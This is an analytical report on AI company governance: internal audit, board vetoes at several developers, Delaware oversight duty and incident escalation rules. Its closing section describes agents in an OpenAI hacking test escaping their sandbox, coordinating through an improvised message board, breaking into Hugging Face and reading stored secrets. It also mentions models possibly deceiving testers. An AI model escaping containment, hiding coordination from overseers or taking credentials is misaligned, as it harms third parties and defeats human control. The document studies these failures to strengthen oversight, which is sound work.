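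There are good arguments for leaving such a team alone. Few people can do this work, and an outsider might miss flaws that the builders would see. The British institute for the profession points out in Chartered IIA's *New lines* that the three lines describe roles and relationships, and that a single team may hold a mix of them. The 2026 bank guidance likewise holds that a review's quality depends on its rigor, not on the organization chart. But Chartered IIA's *Explained* notes that financial regulators require first-line and second-line roles to be clearly separated, even though companies in some other sectors blend them.

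Where a company cannot separate the departments, a reasonable compromise is to separate the roles for each decision. The builders can run the tests if someone else chooses the attacks, sets the pass mark before the results come in, and decides whether the filters have passed. Anthropic has gone further in one area with its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which Schuett describes as having an explicit mandate to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail.

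Influence is harder to arrange. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can review and recommend, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company's leaders can also make decisions without its participation. A company can check its challengers' influence by counting how often a challenge led to a delay, a repair or a restriction. If none did in a year of releases, either the first line made no mistakes or decision-makers ignored the challenges.

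The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before anyone has finished validating it. In that case, it suggests telling the relevant people about the model's limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a small group of known customers first.

### What internal audit is

In its looser sense, "internal audit" means any audit that a company's own staff carry out. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out the best-known early procedure of this kind for AI. The procedure is meant to catch problems before a launch and has five stages: auditors settle the scope, map the people and parts involved, collect documents, test the system, and reflect on the results to work out what needs repair.

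Schuett uses "internal audit" in its corporate governance sense, meaning a specific function with a fixed place in the company. This function examines the company's whole system for managing risk, whereas Raji and colleagues' auditors examine one AI system at a time. An internal audit team could still use Raji and colleagues' five stages for a single assignment.

The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board, typically through its audit committee. The board also approves the audit plan, so executives cannot leave an awkward subject off it on their own. Professional standards expect auditors to have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. Auditors should not build or operate the controls they examine, and their pay should not depend on releases. Someone who moves into internal audit from the safety team needs a cooling-off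 period before auditing safeguards they helped design.

Internal auditors can lose their independence in practice. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, a problem that researchers have studied for years in other industries. For instance, an executive might control the audit budget or decide an auditor's next promotion. The board can make such influence harder by setting the chief audit executive's pay itself and by meeting the auditors without managers present. Schuett also recommends outside auditors as a complement, because managers have less influence over them.

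### From scope to follow-up

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a team would work at an AI developer. The auditors first study the company and rank its risks. For each serious risk, they trace the steps that could lead to harm and list the controls along the way, which are candidates for an audit. In the paper's sample plan, the auditors spend 100 days on tests of a model's hacking ability, 100 on the filters that block harmful outputs and 80 on the company's response to incidents.

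Each audit begins with a scope, which states what the auditors will examine and over what period. The auditors then gather evidence on whether each control would work if people followed it, and whether people do follow it. For example, a company might have a sound rule that two people must approve any access to a model's weights. To find out whether staff obey it, the auditors have to compare the approvals with the access logs.

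An audit that only checks documents becomes box-ticking. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling procedures in 2017, but it failed to patch known vulnerabilities, and attackers exploited them. An auditor who read only the documents could have found nothing wrong. Schuett expects a similar problem with safety frameworks, where staff might comply only superficially because a pause is very expensive, which gives them strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors can look for this by attending the meetings where staff discuss test results and by interviewing the participants.

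Auditors usually examine only a sample of cases, so they can miss failures. If staff skip a required review in 10% of cases, a random sample of 25 cases has about a 93% chance of including at least one skipped review. If they skip it in 2% of cases, the chance falls to about 40%. A clean result is therefore better evidence against widespread neglect than against occasional lapses, and a single lapse may be enough to cause harm if the model is dangerous.

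When auditors find a problem, they write a finding with a rating, the likely effect and a recommendation. In an example invented by Gomez and colleagues, a company's incident logs keep too little of each conversation for investigators to work out what happened, and the standard retention rule deleted important data before an investigation. The auditors rate the problem as medium and recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. Management responds with a planned change, an owner and a due date.

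In the example, management makes its change "subject to legal review", which could delay the repair long past the due date. Follow-up should catch this, because the auditors keep the finding open until they have evidence of the repair. They might check whether the full conversations are still there for several sessions that the company flagged two months earlier.

### Schuett's argument for internal audit

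Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some of a developer's risk management practices will not work.
2. The people responsible for these practices will often fail to find or report the problems.
3. The board has to oversee risk, but it gets most of its information from executives.
4. The board therefore needs an independent source of information about how well the practices work.
5. An internal audit function can be that source.
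6. Its benefits outweigh its costs.
7. So a developer needs an internal audit function.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Schuett gives several reasons why tests of dangerous capabilities might mislead. A company may not test for the capability at all, or its laboratory results may be a poor guide to real use. A test that measures only behavior could also fail if the model learned to deceive the testers.

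Incentives support the second premise. The researchers who run many of the tests also develop the models and want to release them, so they might play down a worrying result without realizing it. Good second-line reviewers would find some of these problems, but they are part of management too, and someone else has to check whether their reviews work.

To support the third premise, Schuett points out that outside directors work part-time and that executives may tell them what they want to hear. The example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. Some directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information. Schuett says it is difficult to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. Still, the case shows that a lot can depend on whether a board trusts what executives tell it.

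The most serious objections are to the fifth premise. Few people know both AI and auditing, internal audit has traditionally concentrated on finance, and Schuett found no established methods for auditing frontier AI. Schuett recommends training some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing. An auditor needs little technical knowledge to check whether a joint test took place, but a good deal to judge whether its attacks were realistic.

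There is also little evidence from other industries that the three lines model works. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) called it the most carefully articulated risk management system so far developed, but described its effectiveness as untested. Banks had widely adopted the model, and it did not prevent their scandals. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), writing about financial institutions, found that second-line staff were often too close to the people making profits and lacked the skills to challenge them. Both weaknesses could easily appear at an AI company.

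Internal audit by itself has somewhat better support. Studies have linked it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed the heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk, but they may have felt safer after an audit even if the actual risk had not fallen. These studies make it plausible that internal audit can help an AI developer, but none of them concerned AI or rare disasters, so we don't know how much it would help.

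The sixth premise concerns the burden of internal audit, which takes up senior researchers' time and can delay a release if it finds problems. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that fixing them could have added weeks or months. Schuett suggests the delay might have been in the company's own interest, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors noticed that embarrassment at once, and harm to people outside the company may cost it far less. An audit could therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the company. In any case, Schuett does not want to rely on voluntary adoption, because developers should not be able to "grade their own homework".

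A developer might accept everything up to the fourth premise and hire an outside firm instead. Executives would find it harder to influence an outside firm, but the firm would know the company less well and probably see less of its sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues examine how to combine internal and external audit, among other practical choices.

### Four design choices

Gomez and colleagues set out four decisions for a developer that wants an internal audit function. They compare options, since they had no working example at a frontier developer to study.

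| Decision | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The model, the systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions | Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. |
| Who does it | Employees, an outside firm, or both | Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside. Outsiders look more independent. |
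| How often | Every year, more often, on demand, or continuously | Frequent audits stay current but take time from the safety teams. |
| What auditors can see | Anything from organization charts to model weights | More access allows stronger conclusions but creates more security risk. |

In the misuse example, an audit of the model and its filters could reveal the shared weakness. An audit of the surrounding systems would examine how quickly the company notices and blocks a new way past the filters. An audit of decision-making would check whether the executive who accepted the risk had the authority to do so and saw the full range of the estimate. Each audit can miss something. Systems that detect every successful attack may not show how often attacks would succeed against the next model, and careful decision-makers can still approve a bad release if they are given the wrong facts. Gomez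 and colleagues find that combining the audits gives the most durable assurance, though at the highest cost.

An outside firm hired to do internal audit can start quickly and brings tested methods, but it may also sell consulting to the same company, which gives it a reason to keep the client happy. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mix, in which the company employs its own chief audit executive, who brings in specialists when needed. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018, later moved to a mix, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

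Annual audits are standard for high-risk areas in other industries. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit of a safeguard could be three models behind. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and can follow an incident or an unexpected jump in capability. Automated checks can run continuously, though someone then has to check the automation. Revising the audit plan every quarter takes much less work than doing more audits, because it mostly takes up the chief audit executive's time. It also means the auditors at least look at the right things. More checking is not always better, because boards that receive many uncoordinated reports can suffer from what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue".

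Professional standards call for auditors to have unrestricted access, but every additional person who can reach a model's weights is another possible route for theft. Gomez and colleagues propose giving most auditors only policies and ordinary business records. A few technical specialists would examine the most sensitive material in a secure environment with no outside connection and no way to export data. The company can also limit how long they have access and how much they see. OpenAI set such limits when it let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, inspect the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

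These measures answer much of the security objection, but an executive who does not want an audit can still claim that the evidence is too sensitive to share. If the auditors cannot see enough evidence, they should offer only what the profession calls limited assurance and explain how the gaps affect their conclusions. They should also tell the board who refused them access and why, so that the board can overrule the refusal if the reason is poor.

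### How far companies had got by the end of 2025

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas, including risk governance. Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0% (no mention) through 50% (moderate treatment with important gaps) to 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored governance first, and two others reviewed the results for consistency.

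The median score for risk governance was 20%. The right-hand column below gives the scores for the single criterion on internal audit.

| Company | Risk governance | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% |
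| Magic | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 0% |

Even Microsoft's 50% is uncertain, because its framework does not make clear whether the auditors examine AI risks and controls or only check that staff followed procedure. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, promised internal audits of compliance with its policy, which would not show whether the policy works. The second line was also weak. Seven companies scored 10% or less for having anyone who could challenge management, and none scored more than 50%. No company had a central function to coordinate how it managed AI risk.

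Much of this would be easy to improve. A company that copied the best governance provision found at any of the twelve would score 75%. The equivalent figure for methods of analyzing risk is 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods of analysis may not exist yet, whereas companies could adopt governance practices that banks and airlines have used for decades.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, and actual practice may be better or worse. Large listed technology companies generally have internal audit teams, so a zero for Amazon or Meta means that the company's framework gives its audit team no role in AI risk. A company could earn a high score by describing a process that works badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems and published their reasons for each score so that readers can disagree. SaferAI had some stake in the results. The criteria come from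 the risk management process that Campos and colleagues designed at SaferAI, which also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came second on governance.

Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Google issued version 3.1 of its framework in 2026.

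## The board and the power to stop

Internal auditors report to the board, but their findings achieve little if the board cannot act on them. Suppose an auditor tells the directors that six of the last ten releases went out without anyone testing their filters together, and that the next model is due in a week. What the directors can do depends on which of four powers they have.

Companies tend to use "oversight" for four different powers. A body with the right to be informed receives the test results and can ask about them. A body with the power to advise can recommend a delay, which the decision-maker may refuse. A body with a veto can stop the release, and one with the power of removal can replace the people who decide. Having one of these powers does not mean having another. For example, a majority shareholder can replace the whole board without having seen any test results, and a safety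 team that sees all the results may be unable to delay a release.

Vetoes also vary in strength. Under an ordinary veto, a release goes ahead unless the body objects, while under an approval right it waits until the body agrees. If nobody has told the directors about a problem, they have no reason to use an ordinary veto, but under an approval right someone must still make the case to them for release.

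The table sets out who holds each power at five developers, as far as their documents allow.

| Company | To be informed | To advise | To veto a release | To remove the people who decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chair of the foundation's safety committee gets the safety information that the company's board gets. | Safety Advisory Group | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board can remove the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. |
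| Anthropic | The board has a safety and risk committee. | Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy. A board veto is unclear. | The Trust, for most directors. The founders, for the rest. |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Responsibility and Safety Council | An unnamed "governance function" | Alphabet's board. Two founders hold about half of the shareholder votes. |
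| Meta | A leadership team | Reviewers from several disciplines | The same leadership team | The board. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes. |
| xAI | Risk owners | No body named | No body named | Elon Musk, who controls the parent company, SpaceX |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group can only advise. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

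The veto comes from a legal settlement. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has long controlled OpenAI's business. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit holds a 26% stake. California's attorney general, who supervises charities, agreed not to object to the change in return for promises recorded in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025).

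Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and the company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On these matters the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett described the committee's role as "pretty active".

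Unlike most safety promises, these are also enforceable from outside the company. The foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute over the agreement.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a board-level body at a frontier developer can delay a release, though it is unclear from the testimony which models were involved and what changed as a result. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, reported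 the testimony in a September update.

The same update is much more critical of the committee's independence. At the time, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced terms that require the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who is not on the company's board. California's terms require the same. OpenAI appointed one, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. Christiano attends the company's board meetings but has no vote.

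That still leaves most of the foundation's directors on both boards. If the foundation considered removing the company's directors over a reckless release, most of its directors would be voting on their own seats. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Kolter can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information that its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they get on safety. But this access does not help Kolter find out about a problem that executives keep from those directors. The committee could ask for more information, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. It also could not establish whether anyone told the committee about earlier warning signs before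 OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Those models were still in testing, so a veto that applied only at release would have come too late.

The committee's remit covers more than release decisions, but outsiders cannot tell how much more because OpenAI has not published the contract behind the approval right or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

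### November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to remove the company's chief executive in 2023 too. On November 17 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

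Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the legal power to do this. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that they had acted within their discretion. But an AI company is worth little without its staff, and these staff could move to another employer. Many also stood to lose money, because a sale of employees' shares was pending that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board had given no detailed reasons, so even people inclined to support it found its decision hard to defend.

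The outside review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Fortune, however, says the dismissal was reportedly in part about safety, and people often describe it as a conflict between cautious directors and a commercially minded chief executive. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning, but there is no good basis for treating the episode as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous model.

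The episode is better evidence about a board's power to remove people than about its power to veto a release. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatened everyone's job and shares at once, which gave staff and investors a common reason to resist. Delaying one model by a month does them far less harm, which may be why apparently no one resisted the committee's two requests. A board that can only remove people might have no usable response to a single bad release.

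### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

The main power Anthropic gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust is to remove directors. The Trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and can remove them, through a single special share called Class T. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, unlike most of its employees. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

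The founders hold a different special share. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9%, so they lose whenever the founders vote together. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public vote. For example, if public shareholders then split 60 to 40 on a proposal, the total is also 60 to 40, so the public in effect decides. The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

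The Trust chooses four of the board's seven directors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by TechCrunch, one of the four is a "designated" director. When the Trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. If only one seat works this way, the Trust has three seats to itself, the founders have three, and the employees can decide who holds the seventh.

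Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that stock exchange rules normally require this committee to be independent, but that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most of its board seats. The exemption allows an executive to sit on the committee, which can contest the Trust's choice.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff overturned a board decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, have a formal say over a board seat that may determine the majority. Their vote could protect the company if the Trust acted foolishly, but it could also weaken the Trust when caution would cost employees a great deal of money, which is the situation the Trust exists for.

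Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided whether to stop a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the company's prospectus did not seem to explicitly require deferring to the board on such questions. In October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. It is unclear whether they could stop a release.

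Accounts of the Trust's own powers conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic explicitly denies in the prospectus that the trustees have authority over daily management or strategy, and that their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. The second account fits better with the rest of the structure. To stop a release that the chief executive wants, the Trust would have to find directors willing to oppose it and seat enough of them to win a vote. It might manage that over several months if a company kept taking bad risks, but it could hardly do so in the week before a launch. Still, executives who know that the Trust can replace directors may be more careful from the start.

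It has also long been unclear whether shareholders could abolish the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything they disliked. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a later analysis by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood shortly before the listing, that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Any such mechanism would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

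### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three developers belong to larger companies or have a single dominant shareholder, and their frameworks give no outside body a veto. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a model should proceed, and a separate council deals with extreme risks from more general systems. The body that accepts the residual risk is unnamed, and outsiders cannot tell whether its members are independent of the people who want the release.

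Under Meta's 2025 framework, reviewers from several disciplines examine a model's residual risk, and a leadership team can then approve the model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. The team has a real veto, but it is made up of executives. Meta's shareholders could not easily intervene, because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.

xAI's 2025 framework provides for risk owners and says little about who can overrule them. The company was once a public benefit corporation in Nevada and gave up that status in 2024. SpaceX, which Musk controls, bought it in February 2026. The person who could remove xAI's decision-makers is therefore also the person with the most to gain from its success.

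### Ethics boards

Some companies have sought outside judgment from an ethics board, a group of experts that advises on the ethics of the company's work but usually has no other power. Google announced an external advisory council on AI in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after protests over two of its members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven members of an AI ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting the board. Axon paused the plan amid the outcry. The resignations were a consequence in Bovens's sense, because they brought Axon bad publicity, but the members could impose it only once, by giving up their seats.

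A company can give an ethics board binding power. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, and a trust keeps its funding outside the company's daily control. Its authority covers posts but not the release of AI models. A company could sign a similar contract for model releases. The nearest existing example is the agreement behind OpenAI's committee.

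### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

Directors can also have strong powers and never use them. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and a large share of other US corporations, sets a minimum for what directors must do.

The duty is named after Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million over allegations that it had illegally paid doctors to refer patients. In 1996 a Delaware court said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. The state's Supreme Court later said that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore what it reveals.

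For two decades this had little effect. That changed with Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder who sued pointed out that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers knew that tests had found listeria in the company's plants, but the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors. The plants did follow food safety regulations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors themselves had to make an effort to monitor it.

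In 2021 a Delaware court allowed a similar claim to proceed against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of the company's 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and received no regular reports on it. The directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. They settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety.

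Model safety is at least as central to a frontier developer as controlling listeria was to Blue Bell. A board that took these cases seriously would give a committee responsibility for dangerous capabilities and put the subject on its regular agenda. It would tell managers which results they must pass on, such as a test showing that a model gives real help with a pathogen. In the earlier example, the tester's finding reached a manager and went no further, much as the listeria results did. The board would also record in its minutes what the directors asked and what happened next, because a court will look at them.

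Even so, the duty is a weak guarantee. The judge in the Caremark case called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so a board that holds regular but superficial discussions of safety will usually be protected. Shareholders also have to allege specific facts before they can question witnesses, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed which company records they can demand in advance. Any damages go to the company, not to the people harmed. Marchand and Boeing both settled after the courts refused to dismiss them, so neither case led to a judgment that the directors were liable.

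Claims against directors of AI companies face a further difficulty, because a developer might release a model that causes great harm without breaking any rule. Successful claims usually involve directors who ignored a breach of the law, and courts have been reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks that turned out badly. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a claim that Citigroup's directors had overlooked the danger of subprime mortgages. As lawmakers turn safety promises into legal requirements, directors should find it harder to argue that no law was broken.

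Public benefit corporation status protects directors who delay a model for safety from investors angry about lost profit, as 凤凰网 notes, but it does much less to punish directors who fail to delay one. Shareholders at Anthropic who cannot win a vote can still sue over a failure of oversight, but only after the harm has occurred.

### Should a board be able to veto releases?

If lawsuits come too late and removal is too drastic, a veto looks like the best way for a board to influence a particular release. Without one, the final decision usually belongs to a chief executive who also answers for revenue and has promised customers a date. A veto gives a say to someone with less to lose from a delay. It also requires executives to explain their reasons before the release. Staff who know that a committee will ask about joint tests are likely to run them before it meets.

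The usual objection is that directors do not understand the technology, which is true of many boards but less so of OpenAI's committee now that Kolter and Christiano are foundation directors. A director can ask whether anyone has tested two filters together without knowing how to build one, but must be able to recognize a bad answer. Narasimhan will know from the drug industry how a company presents favorable evidence to people who must approve a product. Judging whether a model has hidden an ability during a test requires different knowledge, and a board without it should hire advisers who don't report to management.

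The board's dependence on management for information is a more serious problem, because it can leave even an expert committee misinformed. Executives choose which results go into the board's papers, and they may report an estimate without its range. OpenAI's committee has an approval right, but it apparently has no staff to look for what executives have left out. Internal auditors could do some of this work if they reported directly to the committee. So could a small permanent team with the right to attend test reviews and see the raw results.

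Directors' financial interests are harder to remove. According to Not For Private Gain, two directors whom OpenAI added to both boards in 2026 run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Even the foundation holds a stake valued at close to $200 billion, so a cautious decision that lowers OpenAI's value leaves the foundation with less money to give away. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no such interest, but they are less directly involved in such decisions. A developer could combine the two approaches by giving the approval right to people who hold no shares and do no business with the company.

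Such people might be too cautious, since they would share the blame for a disaster but gain nothing from a useful product. Two formal requests for delay at OpenAI do not suggest excessive caution so far.

A committee's slowness matters most when directors see the evidence late. If the committee first hears about a model a week before launch, it must either disrupt the launch or approve a model it doesn't understand. It can avoid this by agreeing months ahead on the evidence it will need, and by requiring its approval only for models that reach a high capability threshold. A delay may still help a less careful competitor, and executives can ask the committee to weigh that in its decision.

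A board is too slow for emergencies. When a deployed model starts causing harm, the staff on duty should be able to switch it off without waiting for a board meeting. The board's approval is more useful afterwards, when the company wants to switch the model back on and the people who depend on it are pressing for its return.

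## How a finding becomes an action

Staff on duty can switch off a dangerous model in time only if they know which events call for it and have permission to act. The company has to settle both in advance, because an engineer who gets an alert at three in the morning has little time to work out whose experiment it concerns, how serious it might be and who will object if the experiment stops.

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a stated action once it is met. For example, a company might rule that staff must stop any isolated test in which a model reaches the internet. Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority to act on it. Stop authority is the right to halt an activity without asking first. Corrective action is a change that removes the cause of a problem so that the problem does not return. If a server crashes, restarting it is a repair, but corrective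 action requires finding out why it crashed and fixing the fault.

### From detection to closure

A finding should pass through seven steps, each of which leaves a record that someone else can check later.

| Step | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A monitor or a member of staff notices something unexpected. | The time, the source, the model and run involved, and the raw evidence |
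| Classify | Someone compares it with a written scale of severity. | The level, who chose it, their reasons, and what they did not yet know |
| Escalate | They pass it to a person who can stop the activity. | Who received it, and when they replied |
| Decide | That person stops, restricts or continues the activity. | Their name, the options, the reasons, and what would change the decision |
| Act | Staff carry out the decision. | The time of the order, the time the activity ended, and anything still running |
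| Verify | Someone who did not make the repair tests whether it works. | The test and its result |
| Close | A named person approves the corrective action and any restart. | The cause, the change, its owner and due date, and the approval |

A decision to let a run continue can go unrecorded, whereas a decision to stop usually leaves a record because the people whose work it disrupts want to know why. If harm follows, investigators will most need a record of the decision to continue. Whoever makes that decision should write down what they believed at the time. Even one line, such as "probably part of the test, no outside traffic seen", gives the next person something to check.

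Escalation is incomplete until somebody answers. A message in a shared channel may reach nobody at night, so a company can require that an unanswered alert go to the next person after 15 minutes, and that the run stop if nobody replies.

A company should let many people stop a run but only a few restart it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the harm, which is worse than the few hours of work lost to an unnecessary stop.

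Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers much of this chain for one kind of finding, a report from staff that the company has broken the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take corrective action if the report is right, document the report and the findings, and update the board every quarter. If the breach involves a material safety risk, it promises to tell the board at once. It does not promise to check that the corrective action worked.

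### The signals OpenAI received

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. The models worked as agents, taking actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI ran the tests in isolated computing environments called sandboxes and turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Without being told to, the agents got past the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives the fullest account of what staff knew and decided.

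The first signal came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an internal software service as an improvised message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report does not say whom the team told or whether the team had the authority to stop anything. A rule to halt the run after any unauthorized internet access would have required a stop that day, even if nobody understood what the message board was for.

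Besides ending one run, a stop in May could have limited how much the research model that later led the intrusion learned to probe its surroundings. The model was in training during this period, with access to the message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of the model's attempts at probing, which can make such behavior more common.

On June 27, a security tool sent an alert about suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in the hacking test, which were using the message board and moving through the network from the service that hosted it. The on-call staff knew this and advised that the test did not need to stop. They may have thought that odd network activity was normal in a hacking test, but the sandbox was meant to contain it. A rule could have required a stop whenever agents crossed the sandbox's boundary. Agents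 had gained administrator access to the service the day before the alert, but responders did not discover this until July 5.

The service crashed late on July 4 under heavy use by the agents. The next day, incident responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and canceled the agents' credentials. Over two days, they rebuilt the service and blocked the known weaknesses. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

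According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on July 5 did not know about the message board or why the communication between agents mattered. On-call staff had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, so the failure was more one of escalation than of detection. OpenAI's report does not name whoever approved or allowed the restart. A sound restart rule would have required staff to explain what the agents had been doing, as well as repair the service. Agents reached the internet again early on July 8.

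### The intrusion and the shutdown

Between July 10 and July 13, the agents found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to go deeper into the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached some internal data and used accounts or systems belonging to customers of two other services. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

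On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI yet knew that its own agents were responsible.

Another security alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys, from OpenAI's own systems and created an administrator account. In this case staff had the authority to stop the runs and used it, but agents can do a lot in the hours between an alert and a response.

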